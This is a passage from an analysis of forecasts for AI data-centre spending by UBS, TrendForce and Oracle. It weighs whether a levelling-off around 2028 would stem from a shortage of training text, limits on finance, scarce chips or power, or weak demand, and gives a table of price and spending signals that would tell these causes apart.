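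Forecasts like these closely follow the companies' own announcements. UBS raised its figures because the big cloud companies had promised to spend more, so its forecast adds little independent evidence that they will. The forecasts also depend heavily on a few large plans. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. If UBS accepted that plan in full, SpaceX would account for nearly half of the growth UBS forecasts for 2027. TrendForce's nine companies don't include SpaceX.

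Oracle says its capital expenditure will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it expects to pay for growth without outside money. It plans to have more than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of its 2028 financial year, including 7 that it has yet to deliver. At Bank of America's figure of $49 million per megawatt, those 7 gigawatts would cost about $340 billion, though Oracle may not pay for all of the equipment itself. Oracle's reasons for the expected fall concern construction and finance, and it doesn't mention training data.

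### If spending levels off in 2028

If spending levels off in 2028, the timing would fit a text shortage, since Villalobos and colleagues' median date for one is also 2028. It would also fit Nesov's financial limit, the shortage of chip factories and Oracle's building plans. The date alone would not be enough to identify the cause, but prices and the split of spending could help.

| Main cause | Price of renting chips | What developers do |
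|---|---|---|
| Too few chips or too little power | Rises or stays high | Turn customers away and delay runs |
| Too little finance | Falls as buyers drop out | Want more compute but can't borrow or sell shares on acceptable terms |
| Weak demand | Falls | Cut serving first, as customers use existing models less |
| Too little text | Falls, unless other uses take up the chips | Stop enlarging pretraining while serving still grows |

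UBS has published a list of developments that would make it reconsider its forecasts, including slower revenue growth at AI developers, idle cloud capacity and tighter finance. The development most closely related to a text shortage is ever larger investments no longer producing matching improvements in AI, but that could also have other causes, such as poor returns on reinforcement learning.

More direct evidence that a data shortage had stopped the rise would come from a developer that had the chips and money for a larger pretraining run, tried it at a smaller scale, and found that repeated or synthetic text gave too little improvement. It would help to know whether a similar run with new human text had done better. The developer would probably also start paying much more for data. The shortage would explain a plateau in the developer's total spending only if the developer left the freed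 compute unused or gave it up, instead of using it for reinforcement learning or to serve customers.

Once Anthropic is a listed company, its accounts could help explain a halt in the rise, because they separate the compute for serving paying customers from the rest. If R&D compute stopped growing while revenue rose and chips got cheaper, a shortage of money or hardware would be an unlikely explanation. But a text shortage might first slow the improvement of models and only later frighten investors, and by then the plateau would look purely financial.
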